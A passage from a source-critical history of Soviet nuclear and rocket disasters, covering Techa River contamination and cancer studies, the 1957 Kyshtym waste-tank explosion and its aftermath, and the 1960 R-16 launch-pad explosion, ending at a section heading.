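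People also took in radioactive material with their food and water. They used the river for drinking, cooking, bathing, fishing and watering their gardens. Cows drank the water and grazed on the floodplain, which contaminated their milk with strontium-90, as *Reconstruction of Long-Lived Radionuclide Intakes for Techa Riverside Residents* (2011) explains. Even in the early 1990s, fish caught near the riverside villages contained about 450 becquerels of strontium-90 per kilogram (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, *Mayak Health Report*, 2008). In villages a few kilometers from the bank, people mostly drank from wells and were much safer.

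The body treats strontium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where it irradiates the marrow for years. Decades later, researchers found the highest strontium levels in people who had been teenagers when the river was most contaminated, because their bones were growing at the time.

Cochran and colleagues reproduce estimates from the early 1990s of how exposure changed along the river. The effective dose is a whole-body average weighted by each organ's sensitivity to radiation.

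| Village | Distance from outfall (km) | Effective dose (sieverts) | Bone marrow dose (sieverts) | Bone surface dose (sieverts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metlino | 7 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 2.26 |
| Muslyumovo | 78 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.43 |
| Russkaya Techa | 138 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Zatecha | 237 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Near the plant, gamma rays from the mud and banks accounted for 60–80% of the dose. Much of the cesium stuck to the sediment there, while the water carried strontium farther downstream, so people in Muslyumovo received only a sixth of the effective dose that people in Metlino did, but more than 60% of the dose to bone surfaces.

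Mayak's director banned all use of the pond. Builders dug 30 wells in Metlino, and officials moved out the 29 households closest to the shore. But the wells were shallow, their water tasted bad, and nobody had told the villagers about the radiation, so they kept using the pond. They had mostly stopped drinking from it by the end of 1952.

Between May and August 1953, doctors from Moscow and Mayak examined 578 people along the Techa and the Iset, the river it flows into. They diagnosed radiation injury in 200 and suspected it in 54 more. In Metlino they found 98 definite cases among 250 people. They reported that the injuries were getting worse even where people had stopped using river water, and that complications of pregnancy and birth in Metlino had tripled. These diagnoses have the same weakness as those of chronic radiation sickness among Mayak's workers. Still, the doctors were reporting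 to the plant's chief engineer, and they told him that the only real remedy was to move everyone out of the villages on the upper river.

### Moving the waste first and the people later

By then Mayak had moved most of the waste to Lake Karachay. On 7 August 1951 a commission that included Burnazyan and Slavsky, the former chief engineer of the first reactor, had chosen the lake as a temporary site for two or three years. Cochran and colleagues date the move to September.

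Aleksandrov's commission surveyed the whole area that autumn and briefly made matters worse. On 6 October, its investigators let out at least three-quarters of the water in the pond above Metlino so that they could drill into its bed, and a good deal of radioactive mud went with it. Operators then had to release water into the lower river for ten hours to keep Metlino's pond from overflowing.

Mayak discharged 9,500 curies into the Techa in 1952 and between 500 and 2,000 a year from 1953 to 1956. The plant built dams to hold back the contaminated mud and water, finishing them in 1951, 1956, 1963 and 1964. After the second dam closed the valley, only about half a curie a day reached the villages downstream. That dam created a reservoir of 29 million cubic meters, but the plant was sending about 15 million a year into it, so engineers soon had to raise the dam.

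Resettlement was much slower. The authorities moved Metlino's people between 1953 and 1956. Between 1955 and 1960 they moved another 6,300 people from nineteen villages, bringing the total to about 7,500. Standring and colleagues give 1961 as the final year and note that the villagers had received most of their dose before they left. Officials left Muslyumovo, just beyond the cleared stretch, in place and planned to move some of its residents only about half a century later.

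The delay in rehousing Metlino's residents is hard to blame on the race for the first bomb, which was over by then. The managers also had enough information after the summer of 1951. They had good reason to stop the discharges first, because that protected everyone downstream at once. But Metlino had only 1,200 people, and an organization that could build four reactors in three years could surely have rehoused them in less than five.

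### Lake Karachay and the wind of 1967

Mayak went on using Lake Karachay, the temporary site, for more than forty years. The lake originally covered about 45 hectares and was two to three meters deep. By 1990 it held some 120 million curies of long-lived cesium and strontium, about forty times the total radioactivity released into the Techa. An hour on the shore near the waste pipe would have been enough to kill a person.

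The lake shrank and left radioactive silt exposed along its edge. After a dry winter, between 10 April and 15 May 1967, wind carried dried silt containing about 600 curies of radioactivity up to 75 km away. It fell on 63 villages with 41,500 people, mostly on land already contaminated by the 1957 waste explosion. The 4,800 people closest to the lake received an average of 13 millisieverts from the contaminated ground, and the others about 7. Both doses were small, the higher being about a hundredth of the average in Metlino, so any cancers from the 1967 dust would be too few to detect.

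Mayak began filling in the lake the same year. Workers lowered hollow concrete blocks, a meter on each side and open on one face, onto the bottom and covered them with rock and soil. The blocks stopped the weight of the fill from squeezing the radioactive sediment upward. The lake shrank from 51 hectares in 1962 to 15 by 1994, when the plan was to finish filling it in 1995. Covering the lake keeps the dust down but does not deal with the contaminated groundwater, which by the early 1990s had already spread up to 3 km from Karachay and passed under the bed of a tributary of the Techa.

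### Counting cancers along the river

Between 1967 and 1970, Soviet researchers listed everyone born before 1950 who had lived in a Techa village at any time from 1950 to 1952. In 1997 their successors in Chelyabinsk, working with American scientists, added people who had moved in by the end of 1960, for a total of nearly 30,000. This group, the Techa River cohort, includes men and women exposed at every age, and no employer had selected them for good health. The researchers compare people who had higher doses with those who had lower ones, as in studies of Mayak's workers. They had lost track of half the cohort when the joint work began, but later reduced that share to 22%.

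No villager wore a radiation badge, so researchers had to work out the doses afterward. Their set of models, the Techa River Dosimetry System, combines each person's age and history of residence with estimates of how much strontium people in each village swallowed per year and how strong the gamma rays were on the riverbanks. They check the results against measurements of the villagers themselves. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* reports about 23,500 readings of radiation from teeth and 1,200 measurements of bone. From 1974, researchers also measured strontium in more than 12,000 living people with a specially built body counter.

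The strontium doses are therefore fairly well supported, but the external doses are less certain. Many early discharge records are lost or destroyed, and critics have alleged that the releases contained far more short-lived material than the dosimetry system assumed. Mokrov (2007), in *Analysis of reconstruction of the composition of liquid radioactive waste*, proposed instead that the waste had the same mix of radioactive substances as the reactor fuel and the storage tank. Degteva and colleagues revised the composition in their own reconstruction but stress that the doses depend more on measurements of people and the environment than on the release figures.

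As with Mayak's workers, dose estimates that are too low make the risk per gray look too high, so the risk estimates changed when researchers revised the doses. Figures from Krestinina (2024), in *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure in Population Living Near the Mayak*, can be used to separate the effect of the revised doses from that of longer follow-up. Solid cancers are all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues, and the leukemia figures leave out a chronic type.

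| Outcome | Dose system | Follow-up | Number | Average dose (milligrays) | Excess relative risk per 100 milligrays (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid cancer deaths | 2000 | 1950–1999 | 1,923 | 30 | 0.096 (0.027–0.177) |
| Solid cancer deaths | 2009 | 1950–1999 | 1,923 | 35 | 0.090 (0.023–0.168) |
| Solid cancer deaths | 2000 | 1950–2007 | 2,303 | 30 | 0.066 (0.007–0.134) |
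| Solid cancer deaths | 2009 | 1950–2007 | 2,303 | 35 | 0.061 (0.004–0.127) |
| Leukemia cases | 2000 | 1953–2007 | 72 | 300 | 0.51 (0.17–1.5) |
| Leukemia cases | 2009 | 1953–2007 | 72 | 420 | 0.22 (0.08–0.54) |

For solid cancers, the new doses made little difference to the estimated risk, but adding eight more years of deaths lowered it by about a third. For leukemia, revising the marrow doses upward cut the estimated risk by more than half, based on the same 72 cases. Since the average dose rose by only 40%, the revision presumably also changed which people had the highest doses.

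The results for solid cancer cases are similar to those for deaths. *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort* (2015) followed 17,435 people and found an excess relative risk of 0.077 per 100 milligrays (0.013 to 0.15) after adjusting for smoking. When cancer types were considered separately, only cancers of the esophagus and uterus showed a statistically significant effect. This reflects the small number of cases of each type more than it reflects which organs radiation harms.

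The researchers later merged the Techa cohort with a separate one of people exposed to the 1957 explosion. Preston's *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* reports 3,783 deaths from solid cancer among these 47,950 people and an excess relative risk of about 0.06 per 100 milligrays (0.018 to 0.107). Multiplying that by the average dose of 37 milligrays suggests that radiation caused about 80 of the deaths (roughly 25 to 145).

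Leukemia deaths are far fewer, but radiation accounts for a much larger share of them. In an early study, researchers found 37 cases along the Techa when they expected 14 to 23, so they attributed 38% to 62% of the cases to radiation. The first estimate based on individual doses, in 2005, implied that radiation had caused about two-thirds of 49 deaths, or 32. The same rough calculation with Krestinina's latest figures gives a little under 40% of 86 deaths, or about 33, with a range of 17 to 48. The estimated number of people killed has hardly changed, but the share has fallen, largely because the researchers added leukemias from later years and from people with low doses.

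The estimated risk of solid cancer per gray of radiation was about five times as high for the villagers (0.6) as for Mayak's workers (0.12), and the two intervals barely overlap. However, the groups differ in many ways. The workers were healthy adults, for example, and their figure leaves out cancers of the lungs, liver and bones. The villagers' dose estimates may also still be too low, which would make their risk per gray look too high. Akleyev, Degteva and Krestinina (2021), in *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals*, conclude from the population studies that a dose spread over years is as dangerous as the same dose received at once, and that international guidance understates the risk of slow exposure by half. The lower risk among the workers, who were also exposed over years, is a reason for caution about that conclusion.

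In 2018 the Chelyabinsk researchers enlarged the cohort again by adding people born between 1950 and 1960, many of them children of the original members. It now covers 62,592 people exposed on the river or by the 1957 explosion. The lung cancer results so far, which run to the end of 2020, are mixed. Mikryukova and Zavyalov (2025), in *Lung cancer mortality risk in the South Urals Population Exposed to Radiation Cohort*, counted 925 deaths and found an excess relative risk of 0.94 per gray (0.01 to 2.19). They attribute about 32 of the deaths, or 3.5%, to radiation. Silkin and Krestinina (2025), in *Radiogenic Risk of Lung Cancer Development*, studied cases instead of deaths in the 47,234 members who had suitable records. They found 852 cases and an excess relative risk of 0.13 per gray (−0.56 to 1.07), which is indistinguishable from zero. They attribute 1.3% of the cases to radiation, but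 their estimate of 4.9 extra cases is only 0.6% of the total.

The intervals overlap so much that the studies do not really contradict each other. But the first study's interval only just excludes zero, and smokers in that study died of lung cancer at four times the rate of others, so a small error in the smoking records could matter. The evidence of harm to the villagers is much stronger for leukemia and for solid cancers combined than for lung cancer alone. More results may be slow to appear. The US Department of Energy ended its support for the Urals studies after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and many findings were still unpublished in December 2025, according to Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025), in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*.

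## Why did a waste tank explode at Mayak in 1957?

An underground tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak at 4:20 p.m. on Sunday, 29 September 1957. The blast threw the tank's 160-tonne concrete lid 25 meters and released 20 million curies (740 petabecquerels) of radioactivity, six or seven times what the plant had put into the Techa River. Most histories call this the Kyshtym accident, after the nearest town on public maps.

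### How the tank lost its cooling

Mayak opened the storage site in 1953 for its most radioactive liquid waste. According to Cochran and colleagues, it was a buried concrete trench with walls 1.5 meters thick, built for 20 stainless steel tanks of 300 cubic meters each. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so the tanks stood entirely under cooling water, which flowed through a narrow gap between each tank and the trench wall.

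The waste was chemically dangerous too. Mayak's chemists used an acetate-based process to separate the plutonium and uranium, and the leftover liquid contained up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate per liter. Sodium nitrate gives off oxygen when it gets hot, and sodium acetate burns. They were harmless while dissolved in water, but once dry they formed a crude explosive similar to gunpowder, which also gets its oxygen from a nitrate.

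Some of the monitoring instruments failed first, and nobody could repair them because the radiation in the trench was too strong. Meanwhile, liquid evaporated from the tanks. A 300-cubic-meter tank displaces about 300 tonnes of water, so as the tanks got lighter they began to float. This broke the seals on the waste pipes, and some waste leaked into the cooling water.

The plant now had to clean the cooling water as well as the waste in the same part of the works, and it did not have the capacity for both. The operators therefore cooled the tanks only periodically. This reduced the amount of dirty water, but it was safe only if they knew the temperature of each tank, and they could no longer monitor some of them. The cooling then failed in one of the unmonitored tanks. The waste dried out, heated to 330–350 °C and exploded.

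According to Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin's *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (1995), the plant shut down the tank's faulty heat exchanger in 1956 and could not repair it because the design did not allow for repairs. The plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and for more than a year nobody tried to restore the cooling. Rabl, by contrast, writes that nobody noticed the failure, which would make the broken instruments the main problem. If Kabakchi and colleagues are right, the plant knew about the fault and accepted the risk on the basis of a bad calculation.

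### Could the tank have gone a year without cooling?

We can test these accounts by working out how quickly the waste would have heated up. A radioactivity of 740 petabecquerels means 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays a second. About two-thirds of these came from cerium-144 and its short-lived decay product, praseodymium-144. Averaged over the whole mixture, each decay released roughly 0.7 million electronvolts, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The heat output was therefore:

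7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays per second × 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per decay ≈ 80,000 watts

This is 80 kilowatts, about as much as forty electric kettles running day and night.

The amount of liquid this heat had to boil away is uncertain. Many accounts say that the tank contained 70 to 80 tonnes of waste, but a full tank of that size would have held around 300 tonnes. According to Korniushko's slides, *Sekretnyi zavod maiak* (2023), the tank originally held about 256 cubic meters of liquid, and 70 to 80 tonnes remained after it dried, which likely explains the difference. The slides are a weak source, so the table below covers both starting amounts. It assumes that the liquid started at 30 °C and that no heat escaped.

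| Stage | 75 tonnes of liquid waste, including 45 tonnes of water | 256 cubic meters of liquid, including about 220 tonnes of water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming to the boiling point | 2 days | 10 days |
| Boiling off the water | 15 days | 72 days |
| Heating the dry salts to 340 °C | 1 day | 3 days |
| Total | about 2.5 weeks | about 12 weeks |

If no heat had escaped, even a nearly full tank would have dried out and overheated in about three months, so the tank cannot have gone a year without losing any heat. The actual time would have been shorter still, because the waste contained short-lived material and gave off more heat when it was fresher. If all the waste was already in the tank in April 1957, it was producing two to three times as much heat then as in September.

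The fallout is a second clue, because its mixture of radioactive elements matched fuel that had left the reactor about a year before the explosion. The slugs then spent time in the pool and the chemical plant, so most of this waste must have reached the tank after the heat exchanger was off. This fits Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, which says the plant kept adding waste to the uncooled tank until 10 April 1957.

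The explosion came 172 days after 10 April. Drying out a nearly full tank in that time takes an average of 40 kilowatts, only half of what the waste was producing at the end. The other half, and probably more, must have escaped, presumably into the water around the tank. So Kabakchi and colleagues may well be right that the heat exchanger was off for over a year, provided the tank was still losing a good deal of heat in other ways. The plant's specialists may have misjudged how quickly heat leaks out of a buried tank, which is much harder to calculate than how quickly the waste produces it.

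The time needed to dry out the tank also suggests that the failure was not sudden. *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025) dates the loss of cooling to September 1957. Four weeks would have been enough to dry out 75 tonnes of liquid, but not a nearly full tank, unless much of the water had already evaporated. Either way, the plant probably had weeks or months to act.

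### What exploded

Some accounts, including Ondrejcsik and Vass's, name ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer ingredient notorious for industrial explosions. This seems to go back to a guess by American scientists in 1980, who noticed that the fallout contained unusually little cesium and inferred that the plant had removed it with an ammonium compound. Kabakchi and colleagues instead tested sodium nitrate and sodium acetate, the salts that later Soviet accounts described. When hot, the nitrate breaks down into nitrite and oxygen, and the oxygen burns the acetate. In balanced form, leaving out water held in the salts, the reaction is:

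2 CH₃COONa + 8 NaNO₃ → 4 CO₂ + 3 H₂O + Na₂O + 8 NaNO₂

In heating tests on samples of about 100 milligrams, a mixture of 30% acetate and 70% nitrate began to react violently at 385 °C and released 620 kilojoules per kilogram. With only 10% acetate, the reaction began at 370 °C but was slow and released 83 kilojoules per kilogram. Both temperatures are a little above the 330 to 350 °C usually given for the tank, but tens of tonnes of salt retain heat far better than a tiny sample and can start a runaway reaction at a lower temperature. Kabakchi and colleagues repeat an account in which a spark from a faulty instrument set off the salts, which would make the exact temperature less important.

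Estimates of the explosion's force range from 2.4 to 170 tonnes of TNT. Kabakchi and colleagues calculated 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT for 30 tonnes of dry salt, enough to lift the contents about a kilometer, the height the cloud reached. For 75 tonnes of salt, their more energetic mixture would give about 10 tonnes of TNT. According to the slides, the ministry's own commission estimated 25 to 29 tonnes in October 1957, and modern estimates based on the damage run from 8 to 170. Cochran and colleagues give 70 to 100 tonnes, but the true figure was probably lower, because 75 tonnes of salt would have had to release seven to ten times as much energy per kilogram as Kabakchi and colleagues measured.

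### The East Urals Radioactive Trace

About 90% of the radioactivity fell within five kilometers of the tank, mostly as coarse particles. The other 10%, about 2 million curies, rose in the cloud and drifted north-northeast. It reached the Kamensk-Uralsky area in four hours and Tyumen in eleven. The strip of land under its path became known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace.

Officials mapped the trace by its strontium-90, which made up only about 3% of the fallout at first but lasted far longer than most of the rest. They drew the outer boundary at 0.1 curies per square kilometer, twice the level that nuclear weapons tests had already left in the soil. The area inside covered 23,000 square kilometers and included 217 towns and villages with about 270,000 people. Most of that land was only lightly contaminated. About 1,000 square kilometers exceeded the authorities' limit for safe living,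 2 curies per square kilometer, and Soyfer and colleagues report that 117 square kilometers had more than 100.

In the most contaminated 20 square kilometers or so, pine needles absorbed 30 to 40 grays in the first year, and all the pines were dead by the autumn of 1959. Total radioactivity along the trace fell tenfold in three years as the cerium and other short-lived elements decayed. In 1958 the government took 106,000 hectares out of farming, and by 1978 it had returned 87,000 of them.

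### Three villages in two weeks, the rest in two years

Mayak's staff measured radiation along the fallout trail that same night, as far as 105 kilometers from the tank, so they quickly knew roughly where the cloud had gone. On 2 October the authorities approved an emergency program, which included evacuating the nearest villages, Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaevo. Moving everyone out still took one to two weeks, partly because no housing was ready for them. The villagers had to change their clothes and leave their belongings, and workers destroyed the houses and slaughtered the livestock.

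| Time of evacuation after the explosion | Villages | People | Average effective dose (sieverts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7–14 days | 3 | about 1,100 | 0.57 |
| About 250 days | 7 | 2,280 | 0.17 |
| 330–670 days | 12 | about 7,300 | 0.06 |

The doses are from Soyfer and colleagues. Some later accounts put the last group at 8,300 people, but 7,300 fits better with the usual total of about 10,700. Ondrejcsik and Vass give a slightly lower average dose for the first group, 0.52 sievert, of which 0.17 came from radiation outside the body and the rest from material people had swallowed or inhaled.

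The first evacuation was late but still prevented a great deal of harm. According to calculations that Cochran and colleagues cite, people in the three villages would have received about 1.5 to 3 grays in the first month if they had stayed, enough to make many of them seriously ill and to kill some. The later evacuations achieved much less, because those villagers had already received nearly all of their dose by the time they left, and they lost their homes as well.

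The authorities could have helped these people more by replacing their food in the first months. Grain from the 1957 harvest was in the open or in poorly covered stores when the cloud passed, and people ate it. Inspectors confiscated some food, including 240 tonnes of potatoes and 130 tonnes of other crops, but in the first two years this came to only 2–3% of annual supplies of food and fodder. They had no official limit for strontium in the diet until May 1958, and at the time of the accident Mayak's own laboratory was the only one in the two most affected regions that could measure it.

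The historian Kate Brown describes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* how soldiers in protective suits told farmers to bury their crops in pits. Men, women and children did the work with bare hands and often bare feet. She also reports readings of 400 microroentgens a second in several villages, enough for a life-threatening dose within a month. Such readings cannot have been typical even of the three worst villages, where contamination averaged about 500 curies per square kilometer. That average implies around 20 microroentgens a second, or 18 roentgens in ten days, which agrees well with the external dose of 0.17 sievert. Brown's figure may come from hot spots.

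### Soldiers and prisoners on the site

The heaviest contamination was on and around Mayak's grounds, and the plant kept working through the cleanup. Brown writes that the plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency and that its leaders were away in Moscow, where someone eventually found them at the circus. Commanders sent in soldiers to clean up and left prisoners in barracks near the explosion. Several dozen people went to the hospital with radiation poisoning.

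Soyfer and colleagues believe that the cleanup crews included conscripts, prisoners from a nearby camp, police and villagers. Soviet officials and scientists cautiously put their number at 20,000, but only by word of mouth, and Soyfer and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the true figure. The largest recorded dose that Cochran and colleagues found was about 100 roentgens, received by guards at the site, and a dose of that size is very unlikely to kill. We can infer little from it about the doses of prisoners, who may not have had dosimeters, or of soldiers who served a few months and went home. As late as 2019, in *The 1957 accident*, Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues were still using archival documents to assess the cleanup crews' doses.

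Permanent staff had more choice. Brown reports that 3,000 employees quit and left over the following months. The managers spent 11 million rubles persuading the rest that the town was safe. They also protected the town by turning back contaminated vehicles at its gates and barring the soldiers and temporary workers who were cleaning up the accident. Many of the employees who had left asked to come back.

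### Cancer deaths among 21,427 villagers

Doctors from Mayak's hospital examined people from the three nearest villages in the first days and weeks, and within ten months other doctors had seen 2,055 people from seven more. They found lower blood counts but no acute radiation sickness. The counts returned to normal within three to five years.

To look for later harm, researchers in Chelyabinsk tracked 21,427 people from 33 villages, 19 of which the authorities had evacuated. The average dose was 28 milligrays to the stomach, similar to the dose to most other organs, and 78 milligrays to the bone marrow. By the end of 2006, the researchers had recorded 1,039 deaths from solid cancer and attributed 26 of them, or 2.5%, to radiation.

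The figure of 26 is very uncertain. The excess relative risk was 0.057 per 100 milligrays, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.125. Scaling the 26 deaths to the ends of that interval gives a range of less than one to nearly 60. The upward trend depends on the few people with the highest doses, and the researchers did not know what had happened to 16% of the cohort. A companion study of new cancer cases attributed 27 of 1,426 to radiation, but the statistical evidence was slightly weaker.

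Some members of the cohort had also lived along the Techa before 1957 and were exposed twice. *East Ural Radioactive Trace* (Silkin, Krestinina and Akleyev, 2022) counted 2,055 of them in an updated cohort of 21,384 people. By the end of follow-up in 2014, 1,294 cohort members had died of cancer, and the excess relative risk was 0.05 per 100 milligrays (0.002 to 0.11). The result was no longer statistically significant without the people from the Techa.

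The evidence that the 1957 fallout alone caused cancer deaths is therefore weak, much weaker than the evidence for the river. The explosion may still have caused cancer, because the people exposed twice probably included many of those with the highest doses, and any study loses power without them. Other comparisons also point to a small effect. In villages that the authorities never evacuated, infant mortality was no higher than among unexposed people, and leukemia deaths were no higher over the first thirty years.

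### Did 200 people die soon afterward?

Claims of a much larger death toll circulated long before anyone had studied the villagers. The CIA released a file in 1977 that quoted Soviet sources as saying that hundreds had been killed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Zhores Medvedev, who brought the accident to wide attention in the West in 1976, also wrote that hundreds had died of radiation sickness, according to the Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*. In 1989, however, the Soviet news agency Tass reported that there had been no casualties.

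The figure of 200 seems to have changed its meaning over time. A Medley of Potpourri's *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), a blog's copy of an online encyclopedia article, lists an "estimated 200 additional cases of cancer." A newer version of the article states that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness.

An estimate of 200 eventual cancers is reasonable. Ondrejcsik and Vass report an average dose of 0.12 sievert for 10,730 evacuees and 0.005 sievert for the 260,000 people who stayed. Multiplying each group's size by its average dose and adding the results gives about 2,600 person-sieverts. Cochran and colleagues assume one cancer death for every 10 person-sieverts, which implies about 260 deaths. The 26 deaths in the cohort suggest a lower rate of about one for every 23 person-sieverts, which implies around 110 deaths. Both totals are projections, and half of each comes from doses too small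 for any study to detect their effects.

There is no good evidence for 200 early deaths. The villagers' doses were too low to kill many people quickly, and doctors found no acute radiation sickness among those they examined. If hundreds died, they must have been soldiers or prisoners on the site, where the records are poorest. A few unrecorded deaths there are quite possible. Several dozen people were in the hospital, which makes the Soviet claim of no casualties hard to believe. But for 200 people to die, several hundred would have had to receive doses many times the largest on record.

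*The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) gives another figure, 49 to 55 excess deaths, but this comes from studies of people along the Techa. Nearly all of their exposure came from the earlier dumping, so these deaths should not be counted in the explosion's toll.

### Haste without a deadline

No known political deadline fell in September 1957. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb eight years earlier, and there is no evidence that anyone was rushing work on the tank on the Sunday it exploded. Ondrejcsik and Vass write that military pressure led Mayak's operators to ignore safety protocols, but cite no order or production target that affected the tank.

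Haste contributed less directly, through the storage site's design and lack of spare capacity. The builders put instruments and heat exchangers where nobody could repair them. The plant then produced more contaminated cooling water than it could clean, and the operators cut back the cooling instead of plutonium production. Producing less plutonium would have reduced the waste and, in time, the water to treat. Soviet leaders wanted more plutonium, and the second radiochemical plant did not replace the first until 1959. Poverty may partly explain why Mayak had too few treatment facilities, but it had found the resources to build reactors quickly.

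New technology is a weaker excuse here than it was for the first reactor. Nobody had much experience of storing such hot waste, but chemists knew well before 1957 that nitrates mixed with fuel could explode. Someone at the plant also misjudged the uncooled tank. Slavsky, by then the minister, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the head and the chief engineer of the radiochemical plant were mainly to blame because they had grossly violated the rules for storing waste.

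Slavsky had an interest in blaming the plant's managers, since his own ministry was responsible for the storage site and the production targets. But he had a point, because even with a bad design the tank was probably not hard to save. Its 80 kilowatts of heat would boil away about two liters of water a minute, which a garden hose could replace. The operators could have kept the salts wet if they had known how dry the tank was getting and had still had a working pipe into it.

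## Why were so many people beside the R-16 when it exploded in 1960?

On 24 October 1960, the first R-16 was on its launch pad at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan later known as the Baikonur Cosmodrome. At 6:45 p.m., about half an hour before the planned launch, the missile's upper-stage engine ignited, and the flame burst the full tanks of the stage below. Around 250 people were near the missile. Some 90 of them died, including Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces.

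The range's rules required everyone without an essential job to leave before fueling. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Lorenzo von Matterhorn that draws heavily on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that about 100 people were working on the missile and 150 had come to watch. We need to explain why the workers were repairing a fueled missile and why nobody sent the others away.

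### Propellants that could wait in the tanks

The military wanted the R-16 because the R-7 took too long to launch. A crew needed more than 20 hours to prepare an R-7, according to an account written for KPI, a technical university in Kyiv, by O. S. Boltenko, who served at Baikonur for twenty years from 1964.

The R-16 used hypergolic propellants, which ignite on contact with each other. The fuel was a hydrazine compound and the oxidizer was mostly nitric acid. Because the engine needed no spark, it was simple to start, but also easy to start by accident. Both liquids are poisonous, and the acid corrodes the seals in pumps and valves. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, an R-16 could therefore stay fueled for only a few days at a time. This was still a great improvement over the R-7, which used liquid oxygen. The R-16's propellants stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, so crews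 could fuel the missiles in a crisis and keep them on alert.

The designers blocked the pipes between the tanks and the pumps with discs called membranes, to keep the propellants away from the engines until just before launch. The crew would then burst the membranes with small explosive charges, and nobody could test a membrane without destroying it.

A fueled R-16 was also hard to drain. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a reconstruction from documents and eyewitness accounts, notes that the range had no procedure for draining the missile, and that doing so would have left it unusable for another launch attempt. Boltenko explains that it would have had to return to the factory for new seals, and that preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month. Anyone who wanted to stop after fueling therefore had to justify that delay.

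### Ahead of schedule and in a hurry

The official schedule could easily have absorbed a month's delay. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites Chertok, who says the first launch was due in July 1961 and work was running ahead of schedule. Nedelin then cut eight months from the schedule by deciding to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

Like Nedelin, Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful flight for the holiday. His bureau was competing with Korolev's, which was developing a new liquid-oxygen missile, the R-9. The customer and the designer both seem to have wanted to meet the November date, and neither had a reason to restrain the other. Chertok worked for Korolev, so his criticism of Yangel calls for some caution, but his point about the schedule reflects at least as badly on Nedelin.

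In September Yangel sent the missile to the range with many technical problems unsolved, and testing began there on the 26th. Boltenko writes that military and civilian specialists ran tests from morning until late at night, and that factory workers then made changes overnight. On 3 October the State Commission, which Nedelin chaired, set the launch for 23 October. That was 15 days before the holiday, which left time for a short delay but not to prepare another missile.

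The control system gave the most trouble. Because of feuds among the designers, Yangel could not get Nikolai Pilyugin, who had designed most of the major Soviet guidance systems. He turned to Boris Konoplev, a brilliant radio engineer who, by Chertok's account, was not very systematic. Konoplev's equipment had gone through little testing before the engineers installed it, and its instructions were ambiguous. Yangel had also decided that the launch crew did not need an engineering model to practice on, so they fueled an R-16 for the first time on 23 October.

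### 21–23 October: the wrong membranes

The crew rolled the missile out of its assembly building at 8 a.m. on 21 October and had it on the pad at Site 41 an hour later. The first checks went well, and the crew loaded the propellants on 23 October. According to several accounts, Nedelin and Yangel ignored the safety rules and stayed at the pad. About 150 other soldiers and civilians of all ranks also stayed.

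At about 6 p.m. the crew were ready to burst the membranes in the second stage's oxidizer pipe. They had no instrument to show whether a membrane had burst, so technicians climbed into the dark tail compartment of the first stage to listen. They wore no gas masks because these would have muffled the sound. They expected a noise from above, but heard it right beside them, saw a flash near an engine and smelled burnt powder.

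Engineers using a portable lamp found that the control panel had sent the command to the wrong place and burst the membranes in the first stage's fuel pipe. Explosive valves on one of the first stage's three engines had also fired without a command. Then the main distributor, which supplied power to the missile's systems, failed. Late that evening, engineers found that the insulation on a bundle of its wires had melted, causing a short circuit.

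Fuel was also dripping from the missile at 142 to 145 drops a minute, or a little under half a liter an hour if the drops were normal-sized. RussianSpaceWeb dates the leak to around the end of fueling, but Lorenzo von Matterhorn dates it to after the mishap and traces it to a pump's shaft seal. The later time makes more sense if the leak was at the pump, because an intact membrane would have kept fuel out of the pump. The managers judged the leak acceptable and sent men from a chemical unit to contain it.

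Once its membranes had burst, the missile could stay fueled for no more than two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Boltenko gives a limit of 24 hours for any fueled R-16, after which the seals might fail. A two-day limit would have given the crew until the evening of 25 October, enough time to do the last steps one at a time. But if Boltenko is right, the limit had more or less run out by the time of the explosion, and the commission was preparing to launch a missile whose seals it could no longer trust.

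Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, a department chief at the range, proposed draining the missile's tanks and sending it back to the factory. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, later said that his team had also proposed draining it, and NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* attributes the idea to "workers". These accounts may all describe the same proposal. Nedelin refused, and in Chertok's version he declared, "We'll modify the missile on the launch pad," and added that the nation was waiting. In other reports, he shouted that a nuclear war would leave no time for such things.

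Boltenko instead says that the technical leaders suggested replacing the damaged parts on the fueled missile, and the military agreed. He came to Baikonur almost four years after the explosion, so he was not a witness, but he had no obvious reason to shift blame from Nedelin to Yangel's side. Either way, the State Commission chose the repair, and Yangel does not oppose it in any of these accounts.

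Draining the missile would also have been dangerous, because nobody had a procedure for it and the tanks held well over 100 tonnes of poisonous propellant. But the crew could have drained it with the batteries disconnected, and without power the engine could not have received the command that started it.

### 24 October: the last steps in the wrong order

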